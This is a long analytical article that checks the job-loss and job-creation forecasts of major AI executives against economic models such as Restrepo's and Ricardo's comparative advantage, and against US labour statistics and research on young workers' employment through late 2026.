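In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg describes a race between automation and what individuals can do. Automation lets companies meet existing needs with fewer people, while AI gives each person new abilities to meet needs that nobody serves yet. If people's abilities grow at least as fast as automation, they can move into new work before the old work disappears. He says "recent statistics" make this outcome more likely, but he doesn't name any.

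Fore (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*, reads Zuckerberg as admitting in his essay that a "difficult period" may come. In the essay, Zuckerberg attributes that fear to other people, though he accepts that adapting will be challenging.

Zuckerberg expects one-person studios that design custom toys, and personal biologists who work out treatments for individual patients. But he also promises everyone a superintelligent agent that can invent things, and the more he succeeds in giving everyone the same abilities, the harder those abilities will be to sell. A parent with such an agent could ask it for a toy, so the studio would survive only if the parent wanted something the agent doesn't offer, such as another person's taste. Some parents will want that, just as people still buy handmade furniture.

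He also expects companies to become smaller and more numerous. If the typical company shrinks from 10,000 people to 100, the economy needs 100 times as many companies to employ the same number. Amodei counts very small companies among the new opportunities AI will create. He says teams of a few people have already built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But each of these businesses provides few jobs. Fortune (2026) makes a related objection to the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI will increase employment. It argues that young people starting companies is good news but doesn't mean that law firms and accountants are hiring them.

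Zuckerberg's more interesting argument is that computing power will be limited however intelligent AI becomes, so using it for one thing means giving up another. If people can use AI to invent enormously valuable things, it makes little sense to waste computing power on automating bookkeeping.

This resembles the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo developed to explain trade. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary, but she still employs him because typing would take time away from operating. Similarly, people could still do some of the work even if AI were better at all of it.

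### What comparative advantage would pay

Ricardo's argument implies that the secretary will keep his job, but it doesn't determine his pay. Suppose AI needs one hour on one chip to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work. If the chip could earn £40 in that hour by helping to invent drugs, its owner won't rent it out for bookkeeping for less than £40, so the bookkeeper can charge up to £40. Once companies have built many more chips, the best remaining use for another chip might earn £15 an hour, which lowers the bookkeeper's limit to £15. If AI can then do the same work in half the time, and the chip could still earn £15 an hour elsewhere, the limit falls to £7.50.

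**highest possible wage = price of compute × compute needed to do the same work**

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out how AGI would affect a whole economy. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy, logistics and science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which need not expand.

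In his model, AI eventually takes on every bottleneck. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage because compute keeps growing, whereas a surgeon who delegates work has only so many hours in a day. If AI did only half of the essential work and people did the rest, AI's output would grow but people's wouldn't. The resulting shortage of what people produce would raise its price until somebody used compute to produce it. People could still do some of the same work alongside AI, since every hour they work frees up compute for something else.

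AI might never take over some supplementary work. A hotel receptionist could keep his job because the compute needed to replace him is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo's rather bleak explanation is that the receptionist's wage is already below what that compute would cost.

Zuckerberg is right that scarce compute can preserve human work, and the more valuable invention is, the higher the wage it can support. Restrepo offers him some support, finding that an economy trying to maximise welfare should give science priority for compute during the transition. But markets don't necessarily do that. Inventors usually capture only part of what their inventions are worth to society, whereas a company that replaces staff with AI keeps the savings straight away. Zuckerberg plans to sell Meta's extra compute through an auction, where a firm that saves £30 an hour by replacing a clerk will outbid a would-be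 toy designer who expects to make £10.

His promise of far more efficient AI may not undermine the argument. If AI became 100 times as efficient at everything, each chip would also produce 100 times as much in its best alternative use, so its price would rise and the wage limit could stay about the same. Workers are at risk if their own work becomes cheap to automate faster than everything else does. Office workers have reason to worry because they already do much of their work on computers.

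### A richer economy and a smaller share for workers

Restrepo concludes that workers' share of national income goes to zero, although their total pay doesn't fall. In the long run, a person's wage depends on how much compute their work saves, which stays fixed, while the economy grows with total compute. When the world has 100 times as much compute as it would take to replace all human work, workers can receive at most about 1 per cent of income. He cites estimates that total compute could eventually be many orders of magnitude larger than that.

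Total pay doesn't fall because, if workers as a group earned less than before AGI, some of them could set up a zone without AI, where they would produce and earn what they do today. The AI economy must therefore pay them at least as much. This argument holds only if skill and compute are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to compete with data centres for land and electricity. Restrepo thinks this competition would do limited damage, since AGI would help expand the supply of energy and even usable land.

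The guarantee also covers only workers' total income, so a bookkeeper could lose most of hers while an electrician gained more than she lost. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* that construction workers on data centres already earn about 32 per cent more than those on other projects. Restrepo would expect such premiums to be temporary, because the last skill that AI can't replicate is very valuable but its price drops as soon as AI learns it.

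How rough the transition is depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, as Zuckerberg assumes, firms automate tasks gradually, each profession's wages change smoothly, and workers have time to switch. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can fall suddenly. The gradual version is close to Zuckerberg's forecast and the sudden one to Amodei's. The real economy will probably have some of both.

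In Restrepo's model, wages fall until everyone who wants work has it. But many countries have a minimum wage. If employers will pay the bookkeeper at most £7.50 an hour and the legal minimum is £12, none will hire her, even though comparative advantage still applies. People may also refuse to work for very little if they have savings or benefits to live on. In both cases, the fall in the value of their work would lead to job losses, as Amodei predicts, instead of low pay.

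Either way, most income would go to whoever owns the compute, unless governments intervened. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land. Amodei suggested to Axios that the government might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. If AI companies and their suppliers earned $3 trillion a year, as he later guessed they could, this would raise $90 billion, or about $530 for each American worker, which is far less than a salary.

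### Altman and Hassabis

Altman accepts more of Amodei's premise than his calm tone suggests. In his essay "The Gentle Singularity," he wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, and he has said that even chief executives aren't safe. But he expects new work to appear and the world to become much richer. He once wrote that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He is right, but most of that prosperity reached the lamplighter's great-grandchildren, long after he had lost his job.

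The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces the jobs debate to how soon AI can do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy creates new jobs. It puts Altman among "the alarmed", alongside Amodei and Suleyman. That fits what Altman has said about the technology, but in May 2026 he said he doesn't expect a jobs apocalypse. He seems to agree with Amodei about what AI will do and with Huang about how the economy will respond.

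Hassabis forecasts a decade of shakeout and adaptation followed by a renaissance, which implies that jobs will disappear first and better ones will come later. The new jobs will help the people who lost the old ones only if those people can retrain in time, and the record isn't encouraging. At the briefing with Amodei, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase suggested copying the US government's aid to workers after the NAFTA trade agreement, then acknowledged that it hadn't worked because the benefits were too hard to get. Hassabis seems to want more than retraining, and has asked economists to start planning for a new kind of economic system.

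### Do Amodei's numbers fit together?

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 per cent unemployment would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed people in the United States. The US labour force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is about 170 million people. At the June 2026 unemployment rate of 4.2 per cent, about 7 million of them are out of work. That number would rise to 17 million at 10 per cent and 34 million at 20 per cent.

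If those people made up half of all entry-level white-collar workers, the United States would have between 20 and 54 million such jobs. The low figure is about one American job in eight, which is plausible if "entry-level" is defined broadly. The high figure is one in three, which is hard to believe because many Americans work in shops, hospitals, factories and restaurants, and most office workers aren't beginners.

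The jobs forecast could therefore just about produce 10 per cent unemployment, but not 20. Unemployment would reach 20 per cent only if AI also displaced millions of experienced staff, or if the newly unemployed cut their spending so much that shops and restaurants laid people off too. Amodei may well expect something like this. His wording has also become less definite. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in his January 2026 essay that AI would "disrupt" half of these jobs, a word that might include jobs that change a lot but still exist.

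Even 10 per cent unemployment is harder to reach than it looks, because people who lose a job normally find another. If 10 million jobs disappeared over five years, or 2 million a year, and each person took six months to find work, about 1 million of them would be unemployed at any one time. That would raise the unemployment rate from 4.2 to about 4.8 per cent. If all 10 million jobs disappeared within one year, the rate would average about 7 per cent.

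Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has estimated that AI could displace about 15 million American workers over the next decade. Unemployment would reach Amodei's figure of 10 per cent if about 10 million more people were out of work at the same time. But if the 15 million job losses were spread evenly over the decade and each worker was unemployed for six months, they would add less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

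Amodei's forecast depends less on how many jobs are lost than on how long people stay out of work. Losing 2 million jobs a year for five years would raise unemployment to 10 per cent only if almost nobody who lost a job found another in that time. This would be very unusual after an ordinary wave of automation, but it could happen if AI also took the jobs they would have moved to.

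## How the predictions have fared by late 2026

For Amodei's unemployment forecast to come true, millions more people would have to be out of work for a long time, and that hasn't happened so far. About 2 million Americans had been unemployed for 27 weeks or more in October 2026, about the same as in September, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). But his forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

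Few of the six executives' forecasts have both a deadline and an outcome outsiders can check. The executives mostly didn't define success, so the fourth column below gives a reasonable test for each forecast. A stricter or looser test would change some of the verdicts.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | What would count as true | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI that works as a mid-level engineer | January 2025 | End of 2025 | AI completes ordinary engineering work with no more supervision than an engineer gets | Partly true |
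| Amodei: AI writes 90 per cent of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | AI writes nine-tenths of new code across the software industry | True at Anthropic, by his account; missed elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | People write almost no code by hand | Missed |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20 per cent | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Official US rate of at least 10 per cent | Open (4.1 per cent in October) |
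| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Half as many such jobs as in May 2025 | Open |
| Altman: AI that reaches novel insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | AI does much of the work behind a new research result | Probably true |
| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks | June 2025 | End of 2027 | One robot does many kinds of useful work outside a laboratory | Open |
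| Suleyman: most professional computer tasks fully automated | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Firms no longer need people for most of these tasks | Open, but looks unlikely |
| Huang: employment will grow | July 2026 | None | A larger share of people in work once AI use is widespread | Open |

### Forecasts about what AI can do

Amodei made his coding forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, where he also said that AI might write "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. Anthropic got to 90 per cent, but the software industry as a whole almost certainly did not. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites research which found that AI could in theory do 94 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks, but that people made meaningful use of Claude for only 33 per cent. Programmers also use Claude's rivals, so the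 true gap is smaller, but it would have to be much smaller for the forecast to have been right.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have AI that could be "a sort of mid-level engineer" in 2025. AI can certainly write code as well as many engineers, but a mid-level engineer also notices when a request makes no sense and knows which colleague to ask. Eight months after his deadline, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, under human supervision. Human engineers are supervised too, so the prediction seems partly true.

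In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". The Anthropic experiment in which AI models outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem is a modest example. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He presumably meant robots more versatile than robot vacuum cleaners, which have done such tasks for more than twenty years.

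These forecasts mostly got the direction right. Where they failed, it was because the speaker expected the whole industry to move as fast as the leading labs.

### The national figures

US unemployment stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 per cent from March to October 2026. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with an average of 48,000 a month over the previous year. In the last week of November, 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since May 1969, according to Khaleej Times' *US weekly jobless claims drop to more than 57-year low* (2026). That week included Thanksgiving, which can distort the count, but claims have been very low since mid-July.

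This is what Huang would expect so far, but it is weak evidence for his theory. *US labour market regains ground as job growth surges* (2026) reports that Brian Bethune, an economist at Boston College, attributes much of the recent improvement to a jump in federal spending and nearly $12 billion of election spending. Employment also tends to rise as the population grows, so the share of the population in work is a better test of Huang's theory. That share barely changed in October, at 59.3 per cent.

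The statistics conflict even for professional and business services, one of the industries that matter most here, which includes law firms, accountants and consultants. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 70,000 new jobs there in October and an average of 15,000 a month over the previous year. But the payroll company ADP found that employment in the industry had declined over 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The industry also includes temping agencies and waste management, so neither figure covers office jobs alone.

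Companies' explanations for layoffs don't help much in judging whether AI caused them. Oracle tied thousands of job cuts to AI, while Amazon, which cut about 30,000 jobs, said AI did not cause most of them, as Herrera reported in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026). A company might blame AI to look modern, which researchers call "AI washing", or avoid mentioning it for fear of a public backlash. Many technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and would have had to shrink anyway.

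For Amodei's forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise from 4.1 per cent to at least 10 per cent in the 43 months between October 2026 and May 2030, an average of about 240,000 more unemployed people a month. During the recession that began in late 2007, the rate rose from 5 to 10 per cent in 22 months. At that pace, unemployment could stay at 4.1 per cent until about March 2028 and still reach 10 per cent in time. Reaching 20 per cent would take a faster rise than in that recession, because the same pace from October 2026 would bring unemployment to only about 14 per cent by May 2030.

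### McCrory's essay

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. He found that unemployment had not risen any faster among workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate many of the tasks than among workers in less exposed jobs, Lichtenberg reports. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades.

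McCrory doesn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in July 2027, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory and Amodei could both be right, because July 2027 is only 14 months into Amodei's four-year window.

The comparison also misses graduates who have never worked, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, unemployment among experienced accountants and programmers won't show it. McCrory himself notes that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs has softened.

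### The 19 per cent gap for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for these missing beginners in payroll records from ADP. Their data cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how much of each job a language model could do.

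Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline figure compares the two:

**shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19**

A firm that had 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022 and followed these averages would have 89 now. If those jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, it would have 110, and 89 is 19 per cent below that.

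Total employment at ages 22–25 fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs nearly made up for the losses. The 19 per cent gap therefore doesn't mean that AI has destroyed that share of young people's jobs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations have no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

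The gap is getting wider, however. By the same measure it was 15 per cent in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study reported 13 and 16 per cent, but those figures came from a different calculation, so a rise "from 13 to 19" would exaggerate the change.)

Some details fit Amodei's account fairly well. He expected employers to start by not opening new posts, and the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The gap is also largest in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly work alongside it.

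But the losses are still far smaller than he predicted. For employment among young people in exposed jobs to fall to half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to shrink about four and a half times as fast as it has so far. This group is only a rough stand-in for entry-level white-collar workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. These estimates use firms with records going back to 2018 and compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

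| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

With all three adjustments, the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so there might be no gap left.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, but the result is hard to interpret. If firms are hiring fewer graduates for a reason unrelated to AI, the adjustment is right. But AI is especially good at textbook knowledge, which is much of what a degree provides. If firms are hiring fewer graduates for that reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

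The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT. The national gap is therefore probably smaller than 19 per cent.

Unemployment claims in California show a different age pattern. Claims by people with master's degrees and doctorates in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to between 16,000 and 22,000 a month since mid-2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Want an AI-proof job?* (2026). Many claimants in the study were between 36 and 65. But people generally need a work history to claim, so these records exclude most graduates who were never hired. The job losses were also mostly in technology, where pandemic over-hiring is an obvious alternative explanation.

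### Is remote work to blame?

Young office workers may be struggling because their colleagues work from home. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this in *The Broken Ladder* with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

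The difficulty is that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler put the rank correlation at 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

AI and remote work each appear to explain the fall in the junior share of new hires when considered separately. By 2025, that share is predicted to have fallen about 5 percentage points more in a highly exposed occupation like financial analysis than in one like carpentry, equivalent to one hire in 20 being senior instead of junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both explanations in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

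The timing supports their case. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT launched, so AI can't have caused that drop. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also found that new workers in jobs suited to remote work earn less than others, but he found no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

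Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap they found narrowed only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. One possible reason is that the studies measure different things. Suppose a bank hires 40 juniors and 60 seniors one year, then 30 juniors and 45 seniors the next. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of hires, which stays at 40 per cent even though the bank hired a quarter fewer juniors.

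Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the gap kept growing until mid-2026, years after offices reorganised, or why it is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Firms might have been slow to notice that their beginners weren't learning, but this seems unlikely. Remote work probably contributed to the decline before AI could have, and AI may well have added to it since. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects from AI, and their data end in 2025.

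### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Studies of occupations exposed to AI don't show which firms use it. Kharazian and colleagues looked at what firms buy to find out. They linked payments through Ramp, a corporate card and bill-payment company, to employment histories from Revelio Labs, which collects online professional profiles. The data cover 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026.

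In the study, a firm counted as an AI adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The third of adopters that spent most per employee had 10.2 per cent more staff over the following two years than the comparison firms, and 12 per cent more entry-level staff. The other adopters had no detectable change in headcount.

Firms that adopt AI are unusual, which weakens the apparent support for Huang. In general they were already larger, more technical and faster-growing than non-adopters, though Herrera reports that the heaviest adopters were smaller companies, which might have been growing regardless of AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared the heavy adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so just as heavily. This accounts for much of the difference between types of firm, but it can't fully account for timing. A startup that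 raises $20 million in March might buy AI tools in April and hire 30 people over the summer. It would have hired them without the AI because it had the money.

In a post on X, Brynjolfsson raised another problem with the study. Firms that adopt AI may grow by taking customers from firms that don't. Suppose two law firms each employ 100 people, and one adopts AI and grows to 110 while its rival shrinks to 85. The adopter has grown by 10 per cent, but the two firms together employ five fewer people. Kharazian told Herrera that Ramp found no broad job losses outside the heavy adopters. That is somewhat reassuring, though Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

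The payroll company Gusto found a similar pattern among 2,262 of its small-business customers. Those that used AI increased their headcount by about 7 per cent more than the others in the first year, according to Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026). The same objections apply. Both studies are good evidence that a firm can use a lot of AI without shrinking, but neither measures whether the economy has more jobs because of AI.

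### What calm figures can rule out

The executives have predicted AI's capabilities much better than its effects on society. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because none of the social forecasts in the table has reached its final deadline.

The national unemployment rate has moved by at most 0.2 percentage points since March, equivalent to about 350,000 people. If AI had already put several million people out of work for long periods, the rate would be visibly higher, unless new jobs elsewhere happened to absorb about as many.

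Smaller losses, such as the displacement of 15 million workers that Joseph Briggs expects over a decade, would barely move the unemployment rate if those workers found new jobs quickly. Losses on that scale could have begun already, hidden by hiring elsewhere. The AI boom is probably responsible for some of that hiring, since manufacturers of computers, electronics and machinery are taking on staff to equip data centres. Those jobs may not last once the building slows.

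Many firms have also barely started using AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, only 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used it in any part of their work. Surveys of executives put the figure at around 70 per cent or more, but using AI somewhere in a company is a much smaller change than reorganising the company around it.

Most importantly, figures that show little disruption today can't show what will happen when AI completes whole jobs. Huang and Amodei could both expect such figures while people still do the last 10 per cent of the work, but they would disagree about what happens after that.

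A rough calculation shows how much the calm should change someone's mind. Suppose Clara gives Amodei's unemployment forecast a 30 per cent chance and thinks that, if he is right, the rate is equally likely to reach 10 per cent in any month of his window. The five calm months from May to October 2026 should lower her estimate only to about 28 per cent. If unemployment still hasn't reached 10 per cent by May 2028, her estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. If she instead expects a sudden rise in unemployment near the end of the window, the calm so far should change her estimate even less.

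### Forecasts from outside the companies

In July 2026 nearly 200 economists and researchers signed a statement warning that AI could cause large-scale job displacement within a decade. They wrote that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time, which is similar to Hassabis's forecast. The signatories include industry figures such as the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Brynjolfsson, who helped organise the statement, is worried about what comes next, although his own data show no economy-wide displacement.

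Other specialists expect human-level AI much later than the executives do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, published new results in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median tournament forecaster in 2047. These dates are about twenty years later than Hassabis's, but the survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

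In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the 69-year difference seems to come from the wording of the question alone.

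## How the forecasts shift with date and audience

AI Impacts got two dates 69 years apart by wording a question in two ways, so an executive who changes his wording may not have changed his mind. If he moves his date for AGI from 2030 to 2028, he has made a new prediction. If he has always expected AI to both eliminate and create jobs but now talks mostly about the new ones, only his emphasis has changed. If he explains that he meant tasks when people thought he meant jobs, he has clarified a definition and may still expect the same outcome.

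The table gives the six executives' main statements from May 2025 to December 2026, with the people each man was addressing.

| Date | Executive | Venue and listeners | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Axios; news readers | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years |
| June 2025 | Altman | His own blog; general public | Whole classes of jobs will go, but new work will appear |
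| July 2025 | Huang | Axios and CNN; general news audience | Productivity gains cost jobs only if the world runs out of ideas |
| August 2025 | Hassabis | The Guardian; newspaper readers | Ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, maybe ten times faster |
| 16 November 2025 | Amodei | Interview with Anderson Cooper; television viewers | Significant effects on employment within one to five years |
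| December 2025 | Hassabis | Axios; news readers | AGI could be five to ten years away |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | Financial Times; business readers | AI will fully automate most professional computer tasks in 12 to 18 months |
| 5 May 2026 | Amodei | Anthropic's financial services briefing, New York; journalists and the finance industry | Firms can do more with the same resources |
| Late May 2026 | Altman | Commonwealth Bank of Australia event; business audience | No global jobs apocalypse |
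| 6 June 2026 | Huang | Bloomberg; investors | Talk of AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense" |
| 8 June 2026 | Suleyman | *Decoder* podcast; technology listeners | He meant tasks, not jobs |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Essay on his website; policymakers | A "decent possibility" of lasting job loss |
| By early July 2026 | Zuckerberg | Complex; readers interested in popular culture | In theory, more jobs in future |
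| 25–26 July 2026 | Huang | Startup School; founders | Every job changes, and employment grows |
| August 2026 | Zuckerberg | Essay on Meta's website; general public | More employment over time |
| October 2026 | Suleyman | X; his followers | AI will replace about 5 per cent of what people do in a decade |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | The Wall Street Journal's magazine; its readers | AGI in two to three years |
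| October 2026 | Huang | Nvidia's GTC conference, Berlin; journalists | No mass job loss, but some jobs matter less than before |
| October 2026 | Altman | Stanford Graduate School of Business; business students | No job apocalypse, but substantial short-term disruption |
| 2 November 2026 | Altman | ADIPEC energy conference, Abu Dhabi; energy industry | AI can now do many parts of professional work |
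| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Essay on his website; general public | "Everything is happening faster" |
| 1 December 2026 | Altman | AWS re:Invent; cloud customers | A "new renaissance" |

### Altman's admission in Sydney

In late May 2026 Altman told a Sydney conference by video that his industry had been roughly right about the technology but very wrong about its social and economic effects, according to iFeng's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reported that week that he also said AI would not lead to a global jobs apocalypse.

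The economist Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, traces Altman's warnings about jobs back to at least 2015 and quotes him saying in 2023 that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop". He gave no date, so we can't tell how many jobs he thought would be gone by 2026. But in Sydney he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by now, and that his "intuitions were just off", according to Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*. This is the clearest case among the six of a changed prediction about jobs, because he admitted that something he had expected hadn't happened.

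He seems to have changed his mind about how quickly the disruption will come, but not about the outcome. In October he told Stanford's business school that AI would completely take over large parts of today's jobs, though not as fast as many people expect, according to Infobae's *Si vas a entrar al mundo laboral, conviene empezar tu carrera* (2026). He wrote something similar in his 2025 essay.

Altman explained the change by telling CNBC that the industry had underestimated how much people want other people at the centre of things, and that the companies he knows that adopt AI most aggressively also hire the most. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) reports that he had tried letting an AI agent answer his emails and Slack messages, but gave up because the replies lacked a human touch. An experience like that might well change his mind, but it is weak evidence about the labour market.

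The labour data only partly support him. US unemployment was low and steady when he spoke. But he said he had been wrong about entry-level jobs, and the best data on those jobs were moving towards his old view. The gap for young workers in exposed occupations was widening, though he may have expected worse.

OpenAI had also taken a milder line before he did. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published on 25 April, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. It warns against treating AI's ability to do a job's tasks as a forecast that the job will disappear, and concludes that early evidence doesn't show a simple pattern of displacement. So Altman probably didn't adopt his new position just to please an Australian bank. But OpenAI published the framework under "Global Affairs", so it too was written with an audience in mind.

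### Altman at Stanford and in Abu Dhabi

Altman's talks that autumn are useful because they were close together. Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students* reports that he told Stanford students he didn't expect a job apocalypse "in the way that many people talk about" and that change might come more slowly than some forecasts suggest. He said a time of great change was a good time to start a career, and urged them to build something new.

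Within a few weeks, Altman was describing a very fast change at an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. At the start of 2026, he said, AI wasn't generally as smart as the best scientists and couldn't do many of the tasks in professional jobs. Now it was smarter than those scientists and could do many parts of those jobs, according to Jawa Pos' *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (2026). He also told the energy industry that energy supply was the biggest obstacle to AI's growth.

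No labour statistics released between the two talks could explain the difference. Altman may believe everything he said at both, since AI can improve quickly while firms take years to adopt it. But students at Stanford and oil executives in Abu Dhabi would have left with different ideas of how urgent the change is, and each talk gave its audience something to act on.

He doesn't tell every audience that its own profession is safe, though. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman*, he predicted on Matthew Berman's podcast in October that programmers would be busier than ever. But he said AI could take over much of the work of discovery and proof in mathematics, leaving mathematicians to understand the results and find uses for them.

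### Amodei before and after May 2026

Lichtenberg presented Amodei's May briefing as a change of narrative. A year after warning about entry-level jobs, Amodei said companies could do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". When he described people expanding the 10 per cent of a job that AI can't do, he was recalling recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok.

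But Amodei had already made much of this argument two months before his 2025 warning. In the March 2025 transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that programmers will become more productive as long as AI still needs them for some small pieces of the work, but that AI will eventually pick off "all those little islands" in every industry.

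So he expected AI to help workers first and replace them later. He described the same sequence to Anderson Cooper in November 2025. In May 2026 he told an industry that buys his software mainly about AI helping workers, and in June he wrote for lawmakers about the harm from AI replacing workers.

Amodei gave both audiences both halves of his message, but in different proportions, so the shift looks like a new emphasis. At the briefing, he warned that the speed of AI could cause "big disruption". In the June essay, he wrote that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with their existing workforce instead of concentrating on cutting costs.

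The labour data gave him little reason to abandon the 2025 forecast anyway, because the period it covered was only just beginning.

His forecasts have become less specific, however. In 2025 he said what share of jobs could be lost, how high unemployment could go and by when. In June 2026 he wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" and gave no numbers. He may now think big losses are less likely, but we can't tell, because in 2025 he said only that they "could" happen, and both phrases might mean the same thing, such as a 30 per cent chance.

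Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the milder tone. Amodei might have learned something new, or the earlier warnings might have become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulatory politics. Amodei says he issued the warnings so that governments and companies could prepare, and he rejects the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". This is only slight evidence against the second explanation, because someone softening his message for marketing reasons probably wouldn't say so.

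### Suleyman's three positions

Suleyman's June clarification was at least partly fair, since he did talk about tasks in February. But in February he expected AI to fully automate white-collar workers' tasks, and in June, according to Mousicos, he said he expected it to help workers complete them. This was more than a matter of definition, because an accountant whose software helps with a tax return still has to do the return.

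In October he moved further, sharing an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will automate 5 per cent of all work in ten years. In February he had forecast that AI would automate just over half of professional work at computers by August 2027. If such work made up 30 per cent of all work, to take an illustrative figure, that forecast would mean AI automating more than 15 per cent of all work, over three times Acemoglu's estimate in less than a sixth of the time.

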